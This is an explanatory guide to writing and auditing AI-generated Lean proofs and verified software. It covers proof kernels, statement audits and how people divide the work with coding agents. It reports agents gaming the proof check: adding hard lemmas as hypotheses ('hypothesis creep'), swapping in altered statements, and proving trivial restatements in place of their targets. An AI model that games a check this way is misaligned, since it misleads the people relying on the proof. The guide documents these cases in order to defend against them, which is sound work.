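# Writing and Reviewing Formal Proofs and Verified Software with AI

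## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves to people

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are software for writing mathematics in a language that a computer can check. People, or now AI systems, write definitions, claims and proofs in this language, and the software checks each proof step by step until it reaches the end or finds a step that does not follow. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check of this kind, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do the checking by hand, but there are far too many steps for that to be practical.

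Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and it has become the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. For most of Lean's history, people wrote proofs in it themselves, slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who has read almost none of it needs to know exactly what a proof assistant checks to judge what they can conclude from that.

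### One small theorem

Take the claim that order does not matter in addition: x + y = y + x. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and an operation, succ, that gives the next number. Addition then has two rules. Adding zero on the right changes nothing, and x + succ k equals succ (x + k). Neither rule covers a zero on the left, so the claim needs a proof. Here is one:

```
theorem add_swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
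  induction y with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.succ_add, ih]
```

The statement is everything before `:=` on the first line. It names the theorem, declares that x and y are natural numbers, and makes the claim. The rest is the proof, by induction on y, as in the Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean*. When y is zero, both sides reduce to x, the left by the first rule and the right by an earlier theorem about zero on the left. When y is succ k, the claim for k is available as the assumption `ih`. The second rule turns the left side into succ (x + k), another earlier theorem turns the right side into succ (k + x), and `ih` makes the two identical.

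*Addition is commutative*, an online exercise, gives a proof of the same theorem that consists of a single command, `omega`, which runs an automatic procedure for arithmetic. The two proofs have little in common, but this doesn't matter to anyone who uses the theorem later, because they use only the statement. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) makes the general point that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. But he notes that somebody has to repair a proof about a program whenever the program changes, so the proof's structure affects how much work it takes to maintain. He also notes that a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the memory of the machine that checks it.

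A proof can also be missing. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and carry on as though the theorem held, which is a normal way to lay out a long argument before filling in the parts. An author can also add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, to the three that are standard in Lean's logic (the best known is the axiom of choice). *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025) adds the axiom 2 = 3 and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6, with no error message. Lean is behaving correctly, because the conclusion follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, along with any `sorry` placeholders.

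Definitions are easier to overlook. Lean's home page displays a theorem that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. Just above it, the page defines a prime as a number larger than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. If the definition omitted the words "larger than 1", then 1 would count as prime. Since 1 divides every number, the theorem would become trivially true, even though its own text had not changed.

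It matters a good deal who wrote a theorem's definitions and who has reviewed them. Mathematics in Lean usually takes its definitions from Mathlib, the main community library, where people review contributions. Hales puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. A theorem benefits from that review only if all its definitions come from Mathlib.

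All of this applies to software too. According to *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's introductory book, there is no sharp line between verifying mathematics and verifying a system, because once a program is described in mathematical terms, its correctness becomes a theorem. The specification, which sets out what the program must do, serves as the theorem's statement. A specification for a sorting routine might require the output to be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Verified software is software with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and that proof guarantees only what the specification requires.

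### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

Commands such as `induction`, `rw` and `omega` are small programs that search for a proof or assemble one. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that these commands produce a single formal expression. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks that expression. The expression cites earlier theorems by name instead of copying their proofs, so each theorem needs checking only once. *What is the kernel?* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. It is small enough that outsiders have written their own versions.

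This design, which computer scientists call the de Bruijn criterion, lets people ignore possible bugs in the search. If a search program goes wrong, it produces either nothing or an expression that fails the check. Protected kernels are about half a century old. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, recounts how Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that a proof assistant could wall off its rules of inference from the rest of its code. In Milner's architecture, a program can obtain a theorem only by calling those rules. Lean and Rocq also guard against a faulty search, but in a different way. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that their search writes down a certificate, which an independent checker validates afterwards.

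The argument for Milner's search programs, which were modest and written by people, also holds for a language model. The model may misremember a paper, invent a lemma or argue badly for pages. If the kernel is sound, none of these errors can get a false theorem accepted. The arrangement is practical because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Fermat made his claim around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Checking a formal proof, by contrast, means applying fixed rules step by step. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of the kernels now supplied with Lean checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

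Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's, and caught several false ones before anyone tried to prove them. Missing one would not have made the final theorem wrong, because a false lemma has no proof for the kernel to accept. Nor does the final theorem become wrong if a true lemma doesn't match its label. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Justin Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected intermediate results with the published papers and found that some covered only special cases and others rested on different definitions. These differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse the results, but they don't affect the final theorem,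 whose statement takes four lines and mentions only natural numbers, powers and order.

Anyone who relies on a proof checker still has to trust its kernel, which is itself a program. In 2026, people using AI found bugs in Lean's kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit a flaw. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious class. This is a precaution about how much checking to do, not a finding that AI systems cheat in this way.

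### Four questions about a checked proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many of them with Lean code attached. Some readers took the code to settle the matter. Others pointed to the kernel bugs, and to the habit AI systems have of gaming their tests, and concluded that the code showed very little. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has spent years formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, thought both reactions too simple. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena Project blog, he set out four questions to ask of any Lean project, above all an AI-generated one. The website Artificial Wasteland soon put them to its own files, in *The Footprint Moved*. They are:

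1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? A formal statement that means the same as the claim it stands for is faithful, and a statement audit is the human review that tries to establish this. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all (OpenAI had never said that it did).
2. Does the code compile? Lean has to get through every file without an error. This is routine for a small project. For the Fermat proof Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he could say nothing about the result until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.
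3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Compiling does not settle this, as the 2 = 3 example shows. The proof has to be free of placeholders and of axioms beyond the standard ones.
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? The usual precaution is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, as people did in November 2026 with an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an episode that Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes.

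Software does nearly all the work on questions 2, 3 and 4. A person has to start it and read its output, and may need an expensive machine, but the effort hardly depends on how deep the theorem is. On question 1, the Lean Language Reference states explicitly that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Improving the kernel would not change this, because the intention is outside the file, in a paper, a requirements document or a mathematician's head. AI can help compare the formal statement with the intention, but someone then has to decide how far to rely on the AI's reading, and the kernel cannot help with that decision.

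Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that a journal judges both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean cannot help with the second. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, which is correct but uninteresting. Even the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem told mathematicians essentially nothing new mathematically, Buzzard wrote in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026), since he had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem and most number theorists were surer than that. He was impressed that such a formalization had become possible.

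### How the cost of writing fell

Until recently, writing the proof was usually much harder than answering question 1. In *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Buzzard lists the early landmarks. Georges Gonthier verified the four colour theorem in 2004, and in 2013 he and colleagues verified the odd order theorem, a major result in finite group theory. Buzzard says mathematicians took very little notice of this work. Hales's own project was a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) explains the conjecture as the claim that the way supermarkets stack oranges is the densest possible. Hales's formal proof took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

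Verifying software was no less work. Langley cites the retrospective on seL4, an operating-system core that is the classic piece of verified software. The engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. As late as 2024, when Buzzard began his community effort on Fermat's Last Theorem, he had £1 million for five years and had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

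Autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by AI, changed this within about a year. Hales gives the sequence. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced in two weeks and covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. produced a proof about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, at about 500,000 lines, the size of the Kepler proof. In August the Fermat run produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

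Hales's figures work out to roughly 25,000 lines per work-year for Kepler and over a million lines a day for Fermat. The first rate measures people's labour, while the second measures the calendar time of dozens of AI agents working in parallel. Machine-written proofs can also contain many unnecessary lines. Pruning cut the sphere-packing proof from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that about 2.5 million of the Fermat lines are generated boilerplate and that abandoned attempts account for about 7% of the rest. The run used about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), and Buzzard wondered whether it had cost more than his £1 million. Even if the ratio between the two rates is reduced by a factor of a hundred, AI agents still write proofs so much faster than people that the bottleneck moves to a different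 part of the work.

When people wrote formal proofs by hand, somebody had to think about every definition for long enough to get it past the checker, which was usually long enough to notice if it was wrong. When AI writes the proof, nobody has necessarily done that thinking. Reading the whole proof afterwards is not a practical substitute. At one line a second, eight hours a day, the Fermat proof would take about 450 days to read, and nobody understands mathematics that fast. Fermat's claim needs very little of this reading because its statement is so short. But Buzzard points to an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement alone rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. More computing power will produce and check more proofs like that one, but it won't give competent people more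 time to read what the theorems say, so that time is now the scarce input.

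## Dividing the writing between person and AI

One way to save people's reading time is to give AI the work that the kernel can check and leave the rest to people. Many formalization projects in 2026 divide the work roughly this way, with people deciding what to prove and what its terms mean, and AI systems writing most or all of the Lean.

Writing a formal proof has six steps: state the goal, settle the definitions, plan the lemmas, prove them, repair what fails, and clean up. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) documents a project that went through all six in ten days in March 2026. Ilin, a mathematician at the University of Washington, wrote none of the project's 10,445 lines, spent about 50 hours supervising, paid $200 for a subscription and published all 229 prompts. Most of the Lean came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A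 coding agent is a language model that repeatedly edits files, runs commands and reads the results, so it can try a proof, read Lean's error message and try again.

### Stating the goal and fixing the definitions

Ilin's theorem is about a charged plasma that has stopped changing. Under certain conditions, the particles' velocities must follow the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere, the electric field must vanish and the magnetic field must be constant. The Lean version has 12 hypotheses, including four physical equations and several conditions on how smooth the quantities are. Mathlib had no definition of the operator that describes collisions between the particles, so the project had to supply one, along with much else, before stating the theorem.

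A new definition can make a theorem state the wrong thing without Lean reporting an error, so the simplest protection is to avoid new definitions. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an AI-written proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. The theorem's statement uses only definitions already in Mathlib, which prevented the agent from making it trivially true by inventing its own. Research on new topics often can't avoid new definitions. In Ilin's project, an expert reviewer found a misaligned definition after the proof was complete.

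People can keep control of the definitions without typing them. For *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), the researchers chose the targets, definitions, conventions and scope, and agents wrote all the code. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lighter form of control, using software of the same name that lets a mathematician step in while agents are working. In the case study, a mathematician formalized an identity about the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum. The mathematician sent 28 messages, most of them confirming a definition or proof approach the agent had proposed, and confirmed every step that introduced a new core definition. This takes little typing, but the person still has to be able to tell a good definition from a bad one.

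### Freezing the statement

An agent that can't prove a theorem can sometimes change it instead. Here is x + y = y + x again, with one addition:

```
theorem add_swap (x y : Nat) (h : x + y = y + x) : x + y = y + x := h
```

The hypothesis `h` assumes the conclusion, and the proof returns `h`. Lean accepts this without a placeholder or extra axiom because the conclusion does follow from the hypothesis. The trick is obvious in a single line but much harder to see among dozens of technical hypotheses.

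Ilin calls the gradual version "hypothesis creep". When a lemma was hard to prove, Claude Code tended to add it to the main theorem as an assumption. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been lemmas with their own proofs. Ilin complained to the agent, then added a rule to its standing instructions to leave a `sorry` rather than add an unnecessary hypothesis. Both leave the work unfinished, but Lean warns about a `sorry`, while an extra hypothesis weakens the theorem without any warning.

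An agent can also make a statement too strong. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an application for supervising agents, which a team used to formalize the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. (The conjecture is that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must be fully three-dimensional, in a precise sense.) An agent that could not prove one lemma replaced the lemma's statement with a stronger one that was not provable. A mathematician caught the change in review.

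Many people write the main statement in Lean, or at least approve it, before any agent starts on the proof, and then forbid agents to edit it. Agents can still add helper lemmas and rewrite proofs. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, freezes the key propositions and lemmas as well as the main theorems. *Archon*, an open-source tool from frenzymath, provides a file for protected statements. A more cautious practice is to write the top-level statement with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in it are a person's honest mistakes and not something an AI system could exploit.

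Freezing a statement also means that no one has to reread it after every run to check whether an agent has edited it. Patel and colleagues get a similar result without freezing statements. In their add-on for Overleaf, an online editor for mathematical papers, only a person can mark a theorem as audited, and the software removes the mark if the theorem or anything it imports from the project later changes.

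A frozen statement may still be wrong. In the Kakeya project, the Lean version of one proposition assumed that a collection of tubes has a convex hull shaped exactly like a plank, which is impossible. A statement with an impossible hypothesis is vacuously true, and an agent proved it. The proof exposed the error, which earlier reviews had missed, and the team then repaired the statement and checked that its hypotheses could be satisfied.

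Agents that are not allowed to edit a statement need a way to object to it. Ilin sent lemmas to Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover, which proved 111 of 220 submissions and disproved 28. Patel and colleagues count a machine-checked refutation as a successful outcome, and in one of their examples it exposed a hypothesis missing from the original paper. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, and leaves the author every decision that could change what the paper claims.

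*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) presents an agent that can question and modify a statement while trying to prove it, and treats this as an advance over earlier provers. This ability is useful when the statement is false. When the statement is true but difficult, the agent can change it instead of proving it, and an observer may not be able to tell which case has occurred. An agent can propose the change in either case, as long as a person decides whether to accept it.

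### Planning the lemmas

The plan for a large formal proof is often a blueprint, a document that links each piece of the informal argument to its counterpart in Lean. People vary widely in how much of the planning they delegate to AI. The mathematician in the Lea study outlined the proof in a few informal chat messages. Ilin got the outline from Google's Gemini DeepThink in a five-turn dialogue, checked it by hand and found it needed no mathematical corrections.

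Armstrong delegates even the choice of proof to agents, starting from a folder of several published accounts of a theorem. One agent looks for the version that will be easiest to formalize, a second audits the findings, and a third writes the blueprint. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, then maps the statements and how they depend on each other.

A bad plan wastes time and computing power, but it can't make a frozen theorem wrong, because the kernel rejects any proof of a false lemma. Planning is therefore much safer to delegate than stating the goal. Planning may also need less process than it used to. Asher and colleagues built their software around the blueprint, but after six months they concluded that, with current models, maintaining a separate blueprint adds work, and that the blueprint goes out of date and constrains how agents divide up the problem.

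### Definitions that are correct but hard to prove things about

A definition can match its author's intention exactly and still make every proof about it harder than necessary. For example, Lean builds a list by adding elements at the front, and a proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the empty list and still holds after one more element is added at the front. This suits a function that also works from the front, but if a function computes the same result from the back, its author first has to prove extra lemmas about what happens at the back of the list.

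People with experience of a proof assistant choose definitions with the later proofs in mind. If a proof is taking too long, they may go back and change the definition, but an automated prover might not. Lean lets authors put theorems in a `mutual` block, where each can use the others. One user of the automated prover Aristotle set up a theorem this way and later realized that it made the proof unnecessarily difficult. Aristotle did not restructure the theorem, and spent more than 24 hours on what the user called an almost hopeless proof.

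Nothing was wrong with the theorem, so the only symptom was the missing proof. After a long unproductive run, it is therefore worth having someone check how the problem is set up before paying for more attempts. Freezing too many definitions makes the trouble worse, because agents can't improve definitions they aren't allowed to change. Only the definitions that the main statement depends on need to be frozen, and agents can safely replace those used only inside the proof.

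Ilin's project shows how a good choice of representation can save work. The plasma in the theorem fills a three-dimensional torus, which is like a box whose opposite faces are joined, so every quantity has to repeat from one side to the other. After consulting Gemini, Ilin used a Mathlib type that has this repetition built in. With ordinary functions, it would have to be stated as a condition in lemma after lemma. The agents also proved the main argument from an abstract list of 22 components that describe such a space, and showed separately that the actual torus supplies them all. This kept the details of the torus out of the main argument.

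### Proving, repairing and cleaning up

People delegate proofs to AI more fully than any other part of the work, because the kernel checks the result. Inexpensive models often do well enough. Asher and colleagues gave seven models one attempt each at 52 lemmas, and every model proved at least 45, at a cost per proved lemma of about 4 to 53 cents. The test has too few lemmas to rank the models reliably, but a tenfold difference in price at similar accuracy is a good reason to save the strongest model for coordinating the others. Armstrong similarly runs up to eight agents on GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that gets about 80% of the work right, and uses stronger models to fix the rest.

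Most failures need no human attention, because Lean reports an error and the agent tries again. But a supervisor has to catch the ones that compile. In the Lea study, an agent near the end of the project proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the target. This was the only time the mathematician had to make a substantive correction.

Several projects use a second agent to look for such problems. Ilin told an agent to act as a hostile reviewer trying to reject the formalization, and it found false hypotheses, unnecessary assumptions and dead code. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (2026) describes dividing the work between a builder agent, chosen for speed, and an independent reviewer running GPT-6 Astra, with the human authors still responsible for the intended statements. The agents behind *Vertex Operator Algebras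 in Lean* had to record every dead end, with counterexamples, so that later agents could avoid them.

It is less clear how well the AI reviewers work. In the Kakeya project, people later found three more faulty statements, so the team gave its reviewer agents more responsibility. The newer model Claude Fable 5.1 then found errors that earlier review had missed. Neither people nor AI reviewers caught everything, and Asher and colleagues did not measure how much the change to the reviewer agents helped.

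Ilin used the last day to clean up. The agents removed about 3,000 lines and also proved that all 12 hypotheses can hold at once. Expert reviewers on Lean's online forum had suggested this check, which rules out the kind of vacuous truth that turned up in the Kakeya project.

How much more cleaning a proof needs depends on what it is for. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, distinguish a one-off verification, where the code only has to compile and prove the right theorem, from a library that other people will build on. Library code needs definitions that combine well, theorems at the right level of generality and names that people can find. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* is largely about this difference. After the kernel had accepted the proof of Grothendieck's theorem, a Lean expert among the paper's authors reviewed the code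 and still had comments on the definitions, statements, proofs and file organization.

### What two studies from 2025 found

In 2025, it was still unclear how much language models could help with formal proofs. Bayazıt, Li and Si tested five models on two software projects in Rocq in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025). The projects were hs-to-coq, with 187 theorems about a basic library of the programming language Haskell, and Verdi, with 579 theorems about distributed systems. Each model had one attempt at each proof and saw no error messages.

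Context made a large difference. When the prompt included the preceding part of the file and the other results that the original proof used, OpenAI's o4-mini proved 52% of the theorems in hs-to-coq and 30% of those in Verdi. Without either, it proved 28% and 8%. Success rates fell as the proofs got longer. Some of the longer proofs that the models generated for Verdi were identical to the published ones, so the models may have memorized them.

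The quality of the proofs varied widely. For one theorem in Verdi, o4-mini replaced a proof of 29 commands with one of four, because the preceding theorem was its contrapositive. GPT-4o-mini failed to prove a simple theorem about lists because it repeated one command, seemingly without end. These success rates are now outdated, since a coding agent can search a library for the context it needs and read the error messages when a proof fails.

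*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) studied the people using the tools. The paper dates from August 2026, but its data come from 2025, before the surge in coding agents such as Claude Code.

The researchers ran a survey in October and November 2025, recruiting through the social network X, mailing lists and professors who teach Lean. They had 31 respondents after excluding people who had no formalization experience or gave no substantive answers. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about how they wanted to work, about 82% preferred full or partial human control, made up of 15% who never wanted to use AI and 67% who wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control when using it. About 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 41% mentioned wanting it to discover proofs. Unreliability was the main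 complaint, raised by 73% of those who sometimes or always used AI.

The user study ran earlier, between May and August 2025. Seven people, five of them with postgraduate training in mathematics, each received six problems with informal proofs and had to write the statements and proofs in Lean. They had one week to do three of the problems without AI and another week to do the other three with any AI tools they liked, in random order. The problems ranged from solving 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) to a result in topology. Experienced Lean users on the research team counted an answer as correct only if the statement and the proof were both right.

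Access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalization by 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Participants were about 7 minutes slower with AI, but the interval for this estimate runs from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the study doesn't establish whether AI made them faster or slower. Differences between problems mattered more than differences between participants, and nobody solved the geometry problem with or without AI.

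From a selection of the screen recordings, the researchers identified three ways of working:

- Five participants did most of the formalization themselves and used AI for autocompletion or for finding lemmas. They often rejected its suggestions.
- One participant let AI do most of the writing, pasting problems into ChatGPT and Claude and then pasting the error messages back. This person solved only one of the six problems, and took about three times as long on it as the average participant.
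- One participant used nine different tools over the course of the study and kept close control over all of them. On one problem this person deleted most of the AI's code, started again and ended up with a much simpler proof.

The poor result of the second approach is weak evidence against it. The result comes from one person, who also had limited experience of Lean and mathematics, so the study can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the person's skill. The gain of 0.30 is better supported, but it still comes from 42 attempts by seven people. It was also measured with the chatbots, autocompletion and search tools of mid-2025, so it is very weak evidence of how much a coding agent helps.

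### Practice in late 2026

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how quickly formalization spread in one research community. Taylor took a Lean course in the autumn of 2025, missed several lectures and was, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using language models to formalize their papers, and within a month they had formalized two. The code was very poor at first but has improved a great deal. By November more than a dozen people in the community had verified their own papers, and Taylor's co-author Lukas Liehr, who had never used Lean before March, had produced several million lines.

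Taylor estimates that about 10 hours of class time were enough to learn to check confidently that the papers were formalized correctly. The new division of labour requires people to read Lean statements, which takes far less time to learn than writing proofs. Liehr and colleagues practised with a game in which they asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one faithful and one with a subtle error, and tried to tell which was which. Their guide includes a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib.

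Armstrong and collaborators finished seven formalizations in mathematical analysis in two to three weeks, according to Armstrong's figures from October. One of them, of a 145-page paper, took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. They used one or two $200 subscriptions, a server with many processors and a public set of instructions for the agents.

In the 2025 study, most participants wrote most of their Lean themselves. In these projects people write almost none, and they differ mainly in how closely they supervise the agents. Patel and colleagues cite the survey by Collins and colleagues as a reason to let mathematicians intervene during a run. Asher and colleagues started from a similar position. For several months the Kakeya team wrote and reviewed statements while agents proved them. As the models improved, the team found that large groups of unsupervised agents had become more effective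 than user-guided ones. In the last two weeks, one researcher directing Claude agents completed the remaining proof. Asher and colleagues now recommend dropping routine human checks on intermediate lemmas and concentrating on definitions, main statements and whether to accept a release.

That advice seems right for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But the evidence on how much supervision helps is thin. It comes mostly from people describing their own tools and successful projects, and failed attempts are less likely to get written up. Patel and colleagues had one case study and no controlled comparison. Asher and colleagues measured the effect of almost none of their design changes.

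The survey's respondents probably preferred human control for two reasons: they found AI unreliable, and they wanted to keep the creative and strategic part of mathematics for themselves. Better models have already weakened the first reason but don't address the second. Taylor divides the work according to its purpose. Taylor lets AI write everything when the goal is to check quickly that a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements when exploring the structure of a proof or a field. Taylor thinks that formalization led by people, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because the author has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it.

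## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

However a project divides the writing, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement is faithful. A statement audit has six steps. In the first three, the reviewer finds the main theorem, unfolds the definitions it uses and compares it with the source. In the last three, the reviewer uses Lean to try edge cases, confirm that all the hypotheses can hold at once, and prove consequences that ought to follow. These tests are worthwhile because both people and AI systems miss errors when they only read.

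### Finding the headline theorem

A theorem's name is only a label. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce Lean proofs, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. People also confuse stating a claim with proving it. Lean accepts a definition that gives a name to the claim 2 + 2 = 5, because naming a claim doesn't assert it. The reviewer therefore needs to find a theorem with a proof, and then read the statement that follows its name.

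Authors can make this step much easier by indexing their main results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an index file that OpenAI supplied with an earlier release, in August 2026. The file lists twelve main results, each with the exact name of its Lean theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. A reviewer could therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The index also lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human review was still to come.

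Sometimes the main theorem in the code is not the main theorem in the paper. Paper 194 in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960. In his Xena post, Buzzard points out that the main theorem of the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. He calls that an impressive achievement already, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture itself.

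### Counting the October release

Lech's conjecture is one of the 38 or so mismatches mentioned above, which make up 13% of the 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were incomplete. He also writes that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers rather than 290. Two earlier counts also differ. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the release as 722 papers on 372 open problems and gives the share with a complete Lean certificate as 42%. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports 162 manuscripts checked in Lean.

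| Source | Date in 2026 | Stated unit | With Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | Papers | 162 of 722 (22%) |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | Problems | 42% of 372 (about 156) |
| Buzzard | 12 November | Papers | Around 45% of 722 (about 325) |
| Buzzard | 12 November | Theorems | 290 |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the units counted. The release has nearly two papers per problem, so 290 theorems could correspond to 325 papers if some papers share a theorem. Buzzard doesn't explain how the two figures are related, and "around 45%" may be a rough estimate. The figure of 162 is 22% of the papers but 44% of the problems, so Actu Alt Plus may have counted problems and called them manuscripts. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, puts its Lean badges on families of related papers, and its 40 families in theoretical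 computer science contain 73 papers.

The date matters too, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add formalizations as the company obtained them.

Taking 38 from 290 leaves about 252 theorems whose code is at least meant to state the paper's main result, though it may not do so faithfully. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done these checks systematically, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

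### Unfolding the definitions

Once the reviewer has the right theorem, they look up the definition of every term in it that does not come from Mathlib, then every such term in those definitions, and so on until only Mathlib's terms are left. They can skip the lemmas and proofs.

Familiar notation also needs checking. The Lean community's guidelines warn that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for an author to redefine the natural numbers or basic arithmetic, and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. Lean also fills in details that the text doesn't show, and it can fill them in wrongly even when nobody intends to deceive. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to translate a formula for the number of abelian groups of size n. The translation was supposed to compare different ways of multiplying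 the same n elements. But Lean already has a standard multiplication for those elements and used it in every comparison, so all the groups counted as the same one. The translated statement therefore meant that the answer is always 1, which is false for n = 4, where there are two groups.

The time it takes to check a formal statement depends on what Mathlib already contains and has little to do with the length of the proof. One of the October papers is 199 pages long and proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues note that this leaves little room for rigging the statement.

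The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry, is at the other extreme. Someone has submitted a Lean version of it to *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of formal statements where people can report and fix incorrect ones. Buzzard reports that just stating the conjecture, without proving any of it, took more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which still lacks some of the necessary definitions.

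The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 sporadic groups that fit no general pattern. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter for the statement, and finding them requires software. At a minute per line, checking them would take a person about 93 hours.

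A project may also assume results from earlier papers, and the audit has to cover these too. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system of AI agents that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers. When a paper cites an earlier result, Theo can admit that result as an axiom instead of proving it. Two of the seven formalizations needed no extra axioms, and the other five needed one to three each. A reviewer has to compare every such axiom with the published result it stands for.

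Audits get shorter as libraries grow, because each definition needs careful review only once. Mathlib states several famous theorems and conjectures, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked those statements. Under the Lean community's guidelines, verifying any theorem that Mathlib doesn't state requires confirmation by a Lean expert.

### Comparing the statement with its source

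In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a checklist to audit Lean statements their AI system had generated from 479 pages of textbooks and papers. The auditors compared the order of the quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), including any "for all" that the prose leaves unsaid. They checked side conditions, such as whether a set has to be non-empty or a function bounded. They also checked how strong the conclusion was and whether the Lean version had added or dropped an assumption. Some assumptions are easy to miss because they are in a variable's type rather than the list of hypotheses.

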